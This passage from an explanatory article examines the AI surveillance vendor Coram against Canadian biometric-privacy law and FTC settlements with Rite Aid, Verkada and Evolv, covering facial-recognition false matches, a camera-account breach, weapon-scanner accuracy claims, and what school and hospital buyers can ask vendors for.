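Coram also sells in Canada, where private organisations generally need consent and a reasonable purpose to collect biometric data, even for security. In 2023 British Columbia's privacy commissioner found that four Canadian Tire stores had broken the province's privacy law by scanning customers' faces to catch known thieves. The stores hadn't properly told customers or obtained consent, and the commissioner thought consent alone wouldn't have justified the scanning. Quebec requires an organisation to report a biometric database to the provincial regulator at least 60 days before using it. Public schools fall under separate provincial laws.

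### Three federal cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has brought cases against a company that used facial recognition, a camera company and a maker of weapon scanners. All three settled. None of the cases involved Coram, but each concerned a practice or type of claim familiar to its customers.

#### Rite Aid and the wrong faces

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of theft or other trouble. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers around stores, searched them, accused them in front of their families, or called the police. In one store, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The system once sent more than 900 alerts for a single suspect in five days, from over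 130 stores across the country.

Many of the pictures in Rite Aid's database were blurry frames from security cameras or photographs from employees' phones. The FTC said that the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its errors afterwards, and that false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and delete the images, along with any algorithms built from them.

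The order applied to the business that used the software, so a Coram customer can't leave accuracy to the vendor. Like Rite Aid, the customer chooses whom to put on the list and which picture to use. Jain advises that the camera capture at least 50 pixels per foot of the scene and that the person look straight at it in some frames. A 5-megapixel camera with a wide lens reaches that density only within 17 feet. An older high-definition camera with the same field of view would reach it only within about 13 feet. Old cameras are good enough to follow someone in a red coat down a corridor, but many are poorly suited to identifying a face.

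As with gun detection, small error rates add up. If 1,500 students each pass 20 cameras a day, the software checks faces against the school's list of banned people 30,000 times. One false match in every 10,000 checks would produce three wrong alerts a day. Coram advertises a "very low false alarm rate" for facial recognition but gives no number.

#### Verkada and the stolen key

In March 2021, hackers got into Verkada's customer support system and took control of an account with access to all its customers. They could watch live video from more than 150,000 cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals, women's health clinics, schools and a jail. According to the FTC, Verkada learned of the breach only after the hackers told the media.

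The FTC's August 2024 complaint alleged that Verkada had promised "best-in-class" security while failing to require strong passwords or properly encrypt customer data. It also alleged that Verkada had falsely claimed to comply with HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and that employees and an investor had posted glowing reviews without disclosing who they were. Verkada agreed to run a security programme with outside assessments for 20 years. It also paid a $2.95 million penalty for marketing emails that broke the federal spam law, not for the breach.

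Verkada's cameras stored their recordings on site too. Local storage protects a customer if someone breaks into a cloud archive, but not if someone steals an account with access to the cameras. Coram's customers view their video through its cloud service, so they also depend on how well Coram protects its own employees' access. An intruder in a system with an AI agent could ask it when the night guard takes a break instead of clicking through thousands of cameras.

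Coram offers better evidence of its security than of its accuracy. Its *Trust Hub* lists encryption, penetration testing, two-factor sign-in and a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company followed its own security controls over a period of months. A buyer can ask for the auditor's report and read any exceptions the auditor found. Coram also describes itself as HIPAA compliant. The government doesn't certify HIPAA compliance, so a hospital should ask what the claim is based on and get Coram's obligations in a contract.

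Smaller devices can also be a weak point. Ray and Boitey describe a student who hacked a bathroom sensor at his school that listens for gunshots and cries for help. He could use it as a live microphone, disable its detection and create fake gunshot alerts. Its maker, Motorola, fixed the flaw. Schools where an alert can automatically lock doors or call the police should ask who could send a fake one.

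#### Evolv and claims about accuracy

In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv, whose scanners Nashville's schools installed after the Antioch shooting, had deceived customers by claiming that its AI could find weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, while scanners elsewhere stopped students over laptops and binders. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about accuracy and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

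Evolv paid no fine, so the right to cancel was the most valuable part of the settlement for schools, many of which had signed contracts lasting several years. A school buying from Coram could ask for the same right in advance. If Coram expects its gun detector to "eliminate false alarms", as it advertises, it should be willing to let a customer leave when false alarms exceed a number set in the contract.
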